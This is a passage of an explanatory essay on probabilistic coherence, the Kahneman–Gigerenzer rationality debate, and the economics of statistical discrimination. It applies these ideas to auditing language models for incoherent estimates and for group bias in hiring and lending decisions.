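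But the proof doesn't mean that every coherent set is more accurate. The 60/40 estimates are coherent and, on average, nearly twice as inaccurate as the incoherent ones. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give another example in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS, and a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS, and a 1% chance that it doesn't, is incoherent but much closer to the truth.

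Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, describes how the psychologist Kenneth Hammond sorted research on judgment by whether it tests coherence or correspondence (agreement with the facts). Hammond claimed that researchers' conclusions about people's competence depend on which of the two they choose to test.

### Early tests of language models

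Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for a coherent judge. One of these sums is:

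P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' sums departed from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, and those with more added terms came out too high. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a reasoner imagines eight cases, counts how often the event occurs, and then adds one more case in which it happens and one in which it doesn't. The average estimate of a probability θ is then 0.8θ + 0.1. If the true values in the sum above are 30%, 20% and 50%, the estimates average 34%, 26% and 50%. The first two should add up to the third, but they total 60%. Zhu and Griffiths favour such an account, the Bayesian Sampler, although their results don't distinguish it from a rival theory in which random noise distorts the answers.

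### Tests of current models

The best models of late 2026 are nearly coherent on some much harder questions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, using questions that required the model to infer something unstated. In one type, several sources report on a claim, and the prompt gives how often each source has been right before. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the claim is true, the chance that a particular source is careful, the chance that the claim is true if that source is careful, and the chance that it is true if that source is careless. If the model is coherent, its direct estimate for the claim equals the average of the last two estimates, weighted by the chances that the source is careful or careless.

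Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also tests some questions in three wordings to measure how much of the gap persists when the wording changes.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
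| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap comes from fewer questions and gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly vary around consistent values as the wording changes, so averaging its answers over several wordings would help. Gemini's answers stay inconsistent whatever the wording.

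The first two models have gaps of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, but their errors are three or four times as large. Some of that error is unavoidable, because many questions gave the evidence in words such as "usually", from which nobody could recover the exact figure. Still, the gaps are a poor guide to how far each model is from the truth.

Within each model, questions with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, so a large gap was a useful warning. Potash acknowledges that this is partly arithmetic, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Gemini was inconsistent, its direct answer was usually worse, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the figure built up from the parts had the larger error on average. Models that reasoned at greater length weren't more consistent. The two most coherent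 models wrote 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while three of the less coherent ones wrote 4,400 to 7,200.

An auditor's verdict depends greatly on whether the auditor requires exact or approximate coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models met all four of its conditions exactly in at most 0.21% of the pairs it measured. But the nearest coherent answers were typically only 1.5 percentage points away for questions about city locations, and 6.2 points away for word definitions.

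Measured inconsistency also depends on how an auditor extracts the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B broke the complement rule by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the first word of its answer, and by 0.122 when it wrote out a figure. Jev, which returns probabilities directly, broke the rule by only 0.064. It still gave single statements probabilities that were too high, so its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options added up to about 1.14.

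A model can contradict itself across separate conversations, even though it has no memory of the first when it answers in the second. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that someone who estimates the chance of rain in one conversation, and of rain and cold in another, must still obey the conjunction rule. This is right as long as both questions concern the same thing. A model that says 20% of surveyors are women in one conversation and 65% in another may have assumed Northland the first time and Southland the second. The auditor has to state the country in both questions before calling the answers inconsistent.

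### The Linda problem

Psychologists had a similar argument about whether two answers really conflict. In the best-known example, people read that Linda is single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They are then asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the second, which breaks the conjunction rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

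The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attacked this conclusion in a series of papers in the early 1990s. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996, and Gigerenzer replied in the same issue of the journal. He became the leading advocate of *ecological rationality*, the view that a rule of judgment is rational if it works well in the environment where someone uses it.

Gigerenzer (1996) argues in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that Kahneman and Tversky applied a rule of probability without considering what the question meant to the people answering it. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and the feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story. Between 20% and 50% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and on that reading their answer breaks no rule. He also sides with statisticians who hold that probability theory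 concerns repeated events and doesn't automatically apply to a single person like Linda.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call this last position "normative agnosticism" and think it is too permissive. If no rule applies to single events, then someone who gives a 99% chance to both an event and its opposite has made no mistake. They add that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people regard this as true, not meaningless. Gigerenzer answers that if a patient is close to death, a sensible listener asked which is more likely would take the choice to be between this week and the rest of the year, and could reasonably say "this week".

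The point about language is convincing for the Linda question but doesn't explain all the evidence. Most people also preferred betting that Linda is a feminist bank teller to betting that she is a bank teller, although the first bet can't win unless the second does. They made the same mistake when betting real money on a dice game. In another experiment, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "ing", and how many have "n" as the sixth letter. Every word in the first group is also in the second, yet the median estimate for the first was nearly three times as high.

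Kahneman and Tversky then gave the Linda problem to separate groups. One group, asked how many of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, typically chose "13 to 20". Another group, asked about feminist bank tellers, typically chose "more than 50". Gigerenzer objects that this isn't inconsistency, because nobody gave both answers. This defence doesn't work for a language model that answers in separate conversations, because the same model gives both answers.

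### Natural frequencies

Gigerenzer's main empirical finding is that people reason better with counts of cases than with probabilities. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) illustrates this with a disease that has a base rate of 0.1. A test detects the disease with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1. Given these probabilities, most people can't work out how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill. The problem is much easier in *natural frequencies*. Out of 100 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 90 healthy people, 9 also test positive. So 9 of the 18 people who test positive, or half, are ill.

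Given the figures as probabilities, 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After they learned to translate the figures into natural frequencies, 87% did. A two-hour course raised students' correct answers from 10% to 90%, and the rate was still 90% three months later. The gain is smaller for people without training. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined many experiments and found that, in the simplest design, natural frequencies raised correct answers from about 4% to 24%.

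Kahneman and Tversky accept that frequencies help and point out that they were the first to report the effect, in 1983. When people estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% broke the conjunction rule. When people estimated how many men out of 100 fit each description, 25% broke it. Kahneman and Tversky think counts make it easier to notice that one group is part of another. Gigerenzer thinks counts help because they require fewer steps of calculation, and both explanations could be right.

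If people do better when they get the figures as counts, they must have been doing something wrong before. Samuels, Stich and Bishop use this point in *Ending the Rationality Wars* to argue that Gigerenzer largely agrees with Kahneman and Tversky. Gigerenzer's offer to improve doctors' reasoning assumes that it needs improvement, and he measures the improvement by Bayes' rule, the same standard that Kahneman and Tversky use. Kahneman and Tversky never showed that people always reason badly, and in their more careful passages they claimed only that people often do. Samuels and colleagues attribute most of the remaining conflict to exaggeration on both sides.

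The research on frequencies is persuasive about how well people reason but less persuasive about which standards apply. Kahneman and Tversky described the disagreement over single events as normative, not descriptive. They thought people's subjective probabilities should be calibrated, and that Gigerenzer was unwilling to judge those probabilities by any standard. Training people to use frequencies doesn't settle whether "Linda is probably a feminist bank teller" was a mistake.

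### What inconsistency costs

If incoherence were as bad as the Dutch book argument suggests, incoherent people should lose money. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found 107 articles on people whose preferences run in a circle, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and could in theory keep paying to swap one for the next. None reported anyone repeatedly losing money this way. They also found 1,036 articles on people who choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. Only four of these tested whether the inconsistency cost anything. They asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples they had missed, received ten studies, and considered only one worth closer study.

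As they acknowledge, a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless, because few researchers had looked. The four existing studies on the question are also less reassuring than they seem. In one of them, a third of participants reversed their preferences at first, but fewer than 5% still did so after nine rounds in which a trader exploited them. People learned to be consistent because inconsistency was losing them money. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations can't learn from its losses this way, so the same trader could exploit it again in each new conversation.

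Arkes and colleagues' most direct evidence is a study of beliefs in which Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Potash, by contrast, found that inconsistent answers tend to be less accurate, but Potash compared a single model's answers to different questions, while Berg and colleagues compared people with one another.

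Arkes and colleagues also argue that good behaviour can look incoherent. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing changes with the number of apples, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. Yet in both cases the guest follows the same sensible principle of not taking the last piece of fruit.

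Something similar can happen in an audit. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of beacon surveyors are women, but draws women in half of the pictures for a careers poster. This would be incoherent if the pictures were also estimates, but they aren't. The model may be following one rule in both cases, giving figures when users ask for figures and showing both sexes when they ask for a poster. Whether that is a good rule for posters is a question about fairness.

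Also, no reasoner with many beliefs can make all of them consistent. Checking *n* beliefs two at a time takes *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 11,175 for 150 beliefs, and three beliefs can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. So an auditor can reasonably tolerate small gaps between a model's answers and concentrate on the gaps that would change a decision.

### Mistaking noise or good sense for bias

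Gigerenzer (2018) argues that researchers have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors where people make only random errors or none at all. For example, most people think that a series of coin tosses is more likely to contain heads-heads-tails than three heads in a row. Textbooks call this a fallacy, because each string has a one-in-eight chance in three tosses. But in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and three heads in a row in only 3, because one of those sequences, four heads, contains the string twice. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing three heads followed by a tail is about 75%, compared with about 50% for four heads in a row.

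People who have watched many tosses are therefore right about which string they are more likely to come across. They would be wrong to think that string occurs more often in total, because the other string's repeats make up the difference. Whether they have made an error depends on which of these two quantities they were judging.

In another study, students estimated how many Americans die annually from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Gigerenzer attributes this to regression toward the mean, a statistical effect of random error. As evidence, he cites a replication by Hertwig and colleagues, in which predicting the true figures from the estimates, instead of the reverse, made people seem to underestimate rare causes.

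This explanation is incomplete, because random error alone can't make the average estimate too high for rare causes. If the estimates for each cause had scattered evenly around the true number, their average would still have been the true number, however wide the scatter. The students' estimates must have been pulled towards the middle, though this may be sensible when one is unsure.

Random error does distort an audit when it is in the official figures. Suppose women's true share varies across occupations with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and small survey samples add random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. If an auditor plots a perfectly accurate model's estimates against these figures, the expected slope is 25² ÷ (25² + 8²), or about 0.91. The survey error makes the model seem to understate the differences between occupations.

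### When a biased estimate is the better one

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate, and it is biased if its estimates are too high or too low on average. Its variance measures how much they scatter from one sample to another. The expected squared error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

An unbiased estimator with a variance of 9 has a mean squared error of 9. One with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 1 + 4, or 5, so the biased estimator is more accurate. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009) used this trade-off in *Homo Heuristicus* to explain how simple rules of thumb can beat more complicated methods. A simple rule ignores some information and may be biased as a result, but it is less likely to mistake chance patterns in a small sample for real ones.

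The Bayesian Sampler shows how this can make incoherent estimates useful. The table compares two estimates of a probability from eight cases. One is the plain frequency, and the other adds the two imaginary cases, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. The errors are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points.

| True probability | Average after the pull | Typical error of plain frequency | Typical error after the pull |
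|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| 30% | 34% | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 17.7 | 14.1 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 3.5 | 10.2 |

In the first three rows, the pull makes the estimates more accurate, even though they no longer add up. This is consistent with Joyce's proof, because some coherent set of estimates would be even more accurate, but finding it would require estimating all the possibilities together. In the last row, the pull nearly triples the error. The rule works well where most probabilities are moderate but badly for rare events.

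The trade-off also depends on how many estimates someone combines. Random errors tend to cancel when someone averages many answers, but a bias stays the same size. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 answers from the unbiased estimator above has a mean squared error of 9 ÷ 100, or 0.09. For the biased one it is 1 + 4 ÷ 100, or 1.04. The biased estimator is better for a single answer, but the unbiased one is better when someone averages more than five. A company that uses thousands of answers to estimate a total should therefore avoid the biased estimator.

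### Sound reasoning from a skewed sample

Inaccurate beliefs can come from skewed samples as well as from faulty reasoning. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of Samples!* (2000) that many biases arise because people see a skewed sample of the world and describe it correctly, but don't correct for how they came to see it. For example, a medical student might study the earlier disease, which affects 10 people in 100, using the files of 50 sick people and 50 healthy ones. If 45 of the sick people and 5 of the healthy ones tested positive, the student correctly calculates that 90% of the people with positive results in the files are ill. Among the general public, the figure is only 50%. The student's mistake was to choose equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then forget that the files overrepresent the sick.

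*The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (Peter Juslin and colleagues, 2007) gives a related account, in which people are good at noticing the features of a small sample but assume that the whole population shares them. Some features of small samples differ from the population's in a predictable direction. In samples of four, for example, the average squared distance from the sample's own mean is, over many samples, three quarters of the population's variance. Someone who judges from four salaries how widely salaries vary will therefore tend to give too narrow a range and seem overconfident, without having misjudged any of the four.

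Training text is a skewed sample of the same kind. A model that copies the text's 10% share of women surveyors may still have estimates that are consistent with each other. No consistency test could then reveal the error, and better reasoning wouldn't remove it unless the model had information about how the text came to be skewed.

The questions in a test are a sample too. Gigerenzer has argued that people look overconfident because researchers choose unusually tricky questions. Kahneman and Tversky reply that people remained overconfident when researchers picked questions at random, as long as the questions were fairly hard. So an auditor who collects only cases in which a model's expectations fail will learn how the model fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

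### Strong expectations and the place of use

A model can also go wrong by relying on what it learned in training when the evidence in its prompt supports a different answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, argued that such failures can be predicted from the task language models are first trained on, predicting the next word. They had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both. A year later, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason before it answers, did much better but still had more trouble with unlikely sentences.

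Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found the same kind of error with pictures. They altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. Average accuracy was 17.05%. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the models could see more than their answers showed and that familiar surroundings led them to give the usual number. With more reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. The models date from early 2025, so these figures don't establish how well current ones count.

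A model can reasonably expect three stripes on an Adidas-style logo, but how often it is right depends on the pictures it is given. Suppose that in an ordinary collection of pictures, one such logo in 10,000 has a fourth stripe. A model that always answers "three" is right 99.99% of the time on that collection. It is right 50% of the time if an inspector of counterfeit shoes uses it where half of the logos have a fourth stripe, and it is never right on a test set where every logo has one.

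Samuels and colleagues make a similar point about human reasoning. A mental process is accurate only relative to some environment, and they distinguish the kind of information it evolved to handle from the kind it handles today. Someone can reason well about the first kind but badly about the second, so a critic has to name the environment to make a definite claim.

For a language model, the closest counterpart to the environment that shaped it is its training text, and today's environment corresponds to the setting where people use it. The training text is the right comparison for explaining why a model makes an error, but whether an answer is wrong for the person who asked depends on the setting where they use the model.

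A model can also make errors when its bias fits, on average, the place where it is used. Someone who asks a model to count the stripes in a picture wants the number in that picture. Once the stripes are clearly visible, the brand adds no information about their number, just as a trainee's sex added none once the preparatory course was taken into account. A model that answers "three" for a logo with four visible stripes has made an error, even if it would be right about the next 9,999 logos.

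## Telling statistical discrimination from prejudice and from false belief

Suppose a program that screens job applications accepts a man and rejects a woman with an identical record. It may be using an accurate estimate of how men and women perform on average, or an inaccurate one, or it may penalize women regardless of their expected performance. The cause matters because correct statistics would change a decision based on an inaccurate estimate but not one based on prejudice. Economists have tried to separate these causes in human employers for decades, and auditors can adapt their methods to language models.

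### Becker's and Phelps's models

*Taste-based discrimination* means treating people differently because one dislikes their group, whatever one believes about it. Gary Becker described it in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his model, Black and white workers are equally productive, but some employers dislike employing Black workers and will give up money to avoid it (Onuchic, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, 2023). Kenneth Arrow objected that employers without this dislike would make larger profits and eventually take over the market. Later models show how the discrimination could survive. If finding a job takes time and some employers refuse to hire Black workers, Black workers will settle for lower offers, so even unprejudiced employers can pay them less.

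*Statistical discrimination* means treating individuals differently because of beliefs about their group's average or spread. In Edmund Phelps's model of 1972, an employer has no dislike of anyone and wants to know a worker's productivity, *p*. The employer sees only a test score, θ, which equals *p* plus a random error *e* that averages zero. The employer also knows that productivity in the worker's group has a mean of μ. One way to combine the two is to give the score a weight *w* and the group mean the rest:

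estimate = *w*θ + (1 − *w*)μ

The estimate misses the worker's true productivity by (1 − *w*)(*p* − μ) − *we*. If productivity has a variance of σ² within the group and the test error has a variance of σₑ², the expected squared error is:

(1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²σₑ²

This is smallest when *w* = σ² ÷ (σ² + σₑ²). If productivity and test error are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate.

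When the two variances are equal, the score and the group mean each get a weight of one half. Suppose one group averages 60 and another 50, and an applicant from each scores 70. The employer estimates 65 for the first applicant and 60 for the second. The second applicant would need a score of 80 to get an estimate of 65. With a perfect test, the score's weight *w* would be 1 and the group mean would not affect the estimate.

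Phelps's employer may treat individuals differently even if their groups have the same average. Suppose both groups average 60, but the test is noisier for the second group, so the employer gives its scores a weight of one quarter instead of one half. A score of 80 then leads to an estimate of 70 for someone in the first group and 65 for someone in the second, while a score of 40 leads to estimates of 50 and 55. If employers pay workers what they expect them to produce, both groups earn the same on average. But if employers hire only people with estimates above 68, they will hire a smaller share of the second group, because its estimates stay closer to 60.

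### When an accurate belief causes the difference it describes

Phelps's model takes workers' productivity as given. Arrow pointed out in 1973 that employers' beliefs can affect whether workers acquire skills. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) divides theories of statistical discrimination along this line. In theories that follow Phelps, the groups already differ, while in those that follow Arrow, they start out identical and come to differ because of what people believe about them.

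Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed Arrow's idea in 1993. In an invented example of their model, trained workers always pass a test and untrained workers pass it half the time. Employers can see the result but not the training, and they hire anyone who is more than 50% likely to be trained. In each of two groups, 20% of workers would train for its own sake, another 40% would train if it raised their chance of a job by 50 percentage points, and the rest would not train in either case.

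Employers expect 60% of the first group to be trained. By Bayes' rule, a member who passes is trained with probability 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, and gets the job. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of a job from 50% to 100%, and 60% of the group trains. Employers expect only 20% of the second group to be trained. A member who passes is trained with probability 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so employers hire nobody from this group. Training doesn't improve a member's chance of a job, so only the 20% who enjoy it train.

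Both beliefs are accurate, and employers reason correctly from them, so they meet the accuracy and coherence standards. But the belief about the second group is true partly because employers hold it. If they expected 60% of that group to be trained, 60% would train, and both workers and employers would be better off. An auditor can't detect this by comparing a hiring model's estimates with current statistics, and would need evidence of how workers respond when their prospects change.

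### How learning from past hires can keep a false belief alive

Experience doesn't always correct a false belief. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire one worker. The firms share records of past hires and use them to estimate, separately for each group, how well a candidate's visible characteristics predict skill. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. No firm is prejudiced, and the groups are identical.

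If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, firms stop hiring from that group and get no new records that could correct their estimate, so the underestimate can last. If a group's first hires do unusually well, firms keep hiring from it and tend to discover soon that they overestimated it.

Komiyama and Noda prove that whether firms correct their estimate depends on the mix of candidates. If one candidate from each group applies for every job, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate, which improves the estimate. But if one minority candidate competes with more than log₂ *N* majority candidates for each job, where *N* is the number of firms, there is a substantial chance that no firm hires from the minority again after the first trial hires. Komiyama and Noda call this imbalance small, but it means at least 10 majority candidates per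 minority candidate with 1,000 firms, and at least 20 with a million. They propose subsidizing hires from the less familiar group until firms have enough data.

Language models can make a similar mistake. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models allocate tasks among invented groups that did not differ. The models developed biases about the groups anyway and assigned tasks less fairly than human participants did. The problem was worse in newer and larger models.

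A model could also learn less about one group by asking fewer questions about its members. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measured how often models asked for more information before making hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. For the main model, the highest and lowest group rates differed by 8.3 percentage points in hiring and lending, which is no more than chance would produce. But the test had only 12 matched sets of applicants in each area, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

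### Why the same decisions fit several explanations

In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) used the title phrase to name discrimination that results from false beliefs about a group. They reviewed 105 economics papers on discrimination published from 1990 to 2018. Sixty-five discussed whether taste or belief was responsible for discrimination, but only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be inaccurate, and 7 tested whether they were.

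This omission matters because many combinations of taste and belief lead to the same decisions. In the example with equal weights, suppose an employer believes that the first group averages 60 and hires its members if their estimates reach 65, which takes a score of 70. The employer requires a score of 80 from the second group. The table gives three possible explanations for this difference and, for each, how many extra points the second group would need if employers saw an average of several scores instead of one.

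| Believed average of second group | Estimate its members must reach | Extra points needed, one score | Four scores | Very many scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (belief only) | 65 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 55 (belief and taste) | 67.5 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 60 (taste only) | 70 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |

With one score, the employer's decisions are the same in every row. Researchers often try to find the cause by assuming that employers know the facts and comparing their decisions with how the groups actually perform. If both groups really average 60, researchers using this method will attribute the decisions to taste in every row, even though the employer in the first row has only made a mistake. If the second group really averages 50, they will find no taste in any row, even though the employer in the last row thinks the groups are equal and dislikes one of them.

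Extra scores separate the explanations because they gradually remove the part of the gap that comes from belief and leave the part that comes from taste. Bohren and colleagues prove that this works only if the new information is more of the same kind, such as further scores on the same test. Adding a school record to a test score isn't enough, because the employer may think school records are more informative for one group than the other. Even with the right kind of information, researchers can't tell whether the belief is accurate unless they ask employers what they believe and compare the answers with the facts.

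### An experiment with wage offers

Bohren and colleagues did this in an online experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, then asked 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles, which gave nationality, sex, age and details such as a favourite film, but not the worker's score. Employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. An employer who hired someone received one cent per correct answer minus the wage, so one cent of wages corresponds to one correct answer.

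| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Believed gap in scores | Actual gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | +2.72 | −0.65 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +1.89 | +3.32 |

Employers offered Americans less than Indians, even though Americans scored slightly higher, by a margin small enough to be chance. The employers believed that Indians scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the lower offers. Someone who assumed that the employers knew the actual scores would conclude instead that they disliked Americans.

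For men and women, the usual method would find a taste against men worth 2.27 cents, because the gap in wages was smaller than the gap in scores. Accounting for employers' beliefs reduces this to 0.84 cents. Even the remainder may not be dislike, since Bohren and colleagues point out that employers may even out wages because they think it fair. Cautious employers may also have offered less than they expected to earn, which would shrink every gap.

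The employers then learned each group's true average and made ten more offers. The advantage for Indians halved, to 1.07 cents. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to about 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated the real difference in scores. Correcting a false belief can increase discrimination as well as reduce it. Bohren and colleagues didn't ask the employers about their beliefs again, so the remaining advantage for Indians could reflect a preference for Indians or a failure to fully accept the new figures.

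### A test for a language model

An auditor can use the same approach on a model that rates job applicants. Suppose the model rates men five points higher than women when each has a single test score of 70. The auditor asks the model in separate conversations, using several wordings, to estimate the average performance of male and female applicants. The question should be about applicants because women who apply may differ from women in general. The auditor then compares the estimates with applicants' actual results.

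Next, the auditor adds more scores from the same test, all averaging 70. If the model estimates that men average 60 and women 50, and weights the group average as much as one score, these beliefs should produce a gap of 5 points with one score, 2 with four and 0.6 with sixteen. If the gap shrinks like this, belief is the likely cause, and the comparison with actual results shows whether the belief is true. A gap that stays at 5 points must have another cause. The auditor can also give the model the true averages, as Bohren and colleagues did, and see whether its ratings change. Acting on a true belief may still be unfair or illegal.

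### What hiring and lending audits have found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications for 6,006 real entry-level jobs and asked them whether to call each applicant back. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested for a gender gap, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex.

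This design measures the gap but doesn't identify its cause. However, because the models judged the same applications, accurate beliefs about the applicants' average performance can't explain both the early preference for white men and the later preference for Black applicants and women.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) came closer to identifying the cause in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* by also varying qualifications. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 American occupations. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. A comparison of ten of these models with their base versions showed that post-training had increased the advantages for women and Black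 candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty.

Wang and colleagues see parallels with statistical discrimination. The models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. But they treated all three groups less favourably when a résumé listed no work experience and, as a result, no skills. Wang and colleagues attribute this extra penalty to post-training, based on a comparison of post-trained models with their base versions.

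A belief that women are better workers on average would not produce this pattern. In Phelps's formula, the group mean counts most when there is least information, so such a belief should have made women's advantage larger among candidates without experience, not smaller. The comparison isn't a clean test for taste either, because having no experience is a fact about a candidate as well as a gap in the evidence, and omitting a résumé section isn't the same as giving fewer scores on one test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the models' beliefs about the groups are accurate.

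*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) compared loan applicants with the same finances and job applicants with the same skills and experience. Black women with degrees received the highest ratings, exceeding those of white men without degrees by 2.94 points out of 100 for credit, 3.56 for rental housing and 3.66 for hiring. These gaps combine differences in race, sex and education. A degree may help predict whether someone will repay a loan even when current finances are equal, so part of the credit gap could reflect an accurate belief. Repayment records could show how large that part should be.

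### Comparing a model's reliance with the evidence

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured how much a model should rely on information linked to group membership. They used simulated patients instead of job or loan applicants, so they knew exactly what each piece of information predicted. Four models chose which of two patients to treat first. Some fields in the patients' records differed on average between two hidden groups, and Wu and Xiao controlled whether those fields helped to predict a patient's risk.

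They changed one patient's group-linked fields to the values the patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much the model's probability of choosing that patient changed. They then compared this change with the change for a simple statistical program that had learned from the same 80 example patients.

When the fields predicted nothing, the statistical program's choices didn't shift on average, but the models' choices shifted by 21 to 29 percentage points. As the fields became more informative, the program's shift rose to 23 points, while the models' hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted by 24 points when the correct shift was zero and by 21 when it was 23. An audit that recorded only whether the model's decisions changed would have found nearly the same result in both cases, although the first shift is almost entirely error and the second is about right.

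Wu and Xiao traced part of the error to the way they displayed the information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved by 8.6 points when useless fields had labels from "level 1" to "level 4", but its average movement was close to zero when the same categories had arbitrary two-letter codes. The model seems to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need. This led it to favour one group over the other even though the records never mentioned the groups, so the cause was neither dislike of a group nor a belief about one.

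### Where the economic categories fit a model poorly

Becker's employers give up profits when prejudice leads them to turn away productive workers. A model doesn't earn profits, but an auditor can still measure what its preference costs the employer who uses it. Wang and colleagues found that being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, so the models will sometimes choose a woman over a better-educated man. Pairs of identical applications can't measure this cost because neither candidate is better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that, when allowed to decline, most models still picked one of two equally qualified candidates more than 10% of the time. When they had to choose, they tended to pick women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

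A taste should also be fairly stable, but a model's preferences can reverse with the wording of a job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when an advert used inclusive language and penalized them when it used coded language about cultural fit. Saying that such a model simply likes or dislikes a group would be misleading. A model's "taste" is better understood as the part of the gap that remains, under stated conditions, after an auditor has accounted for the model's beliefs.

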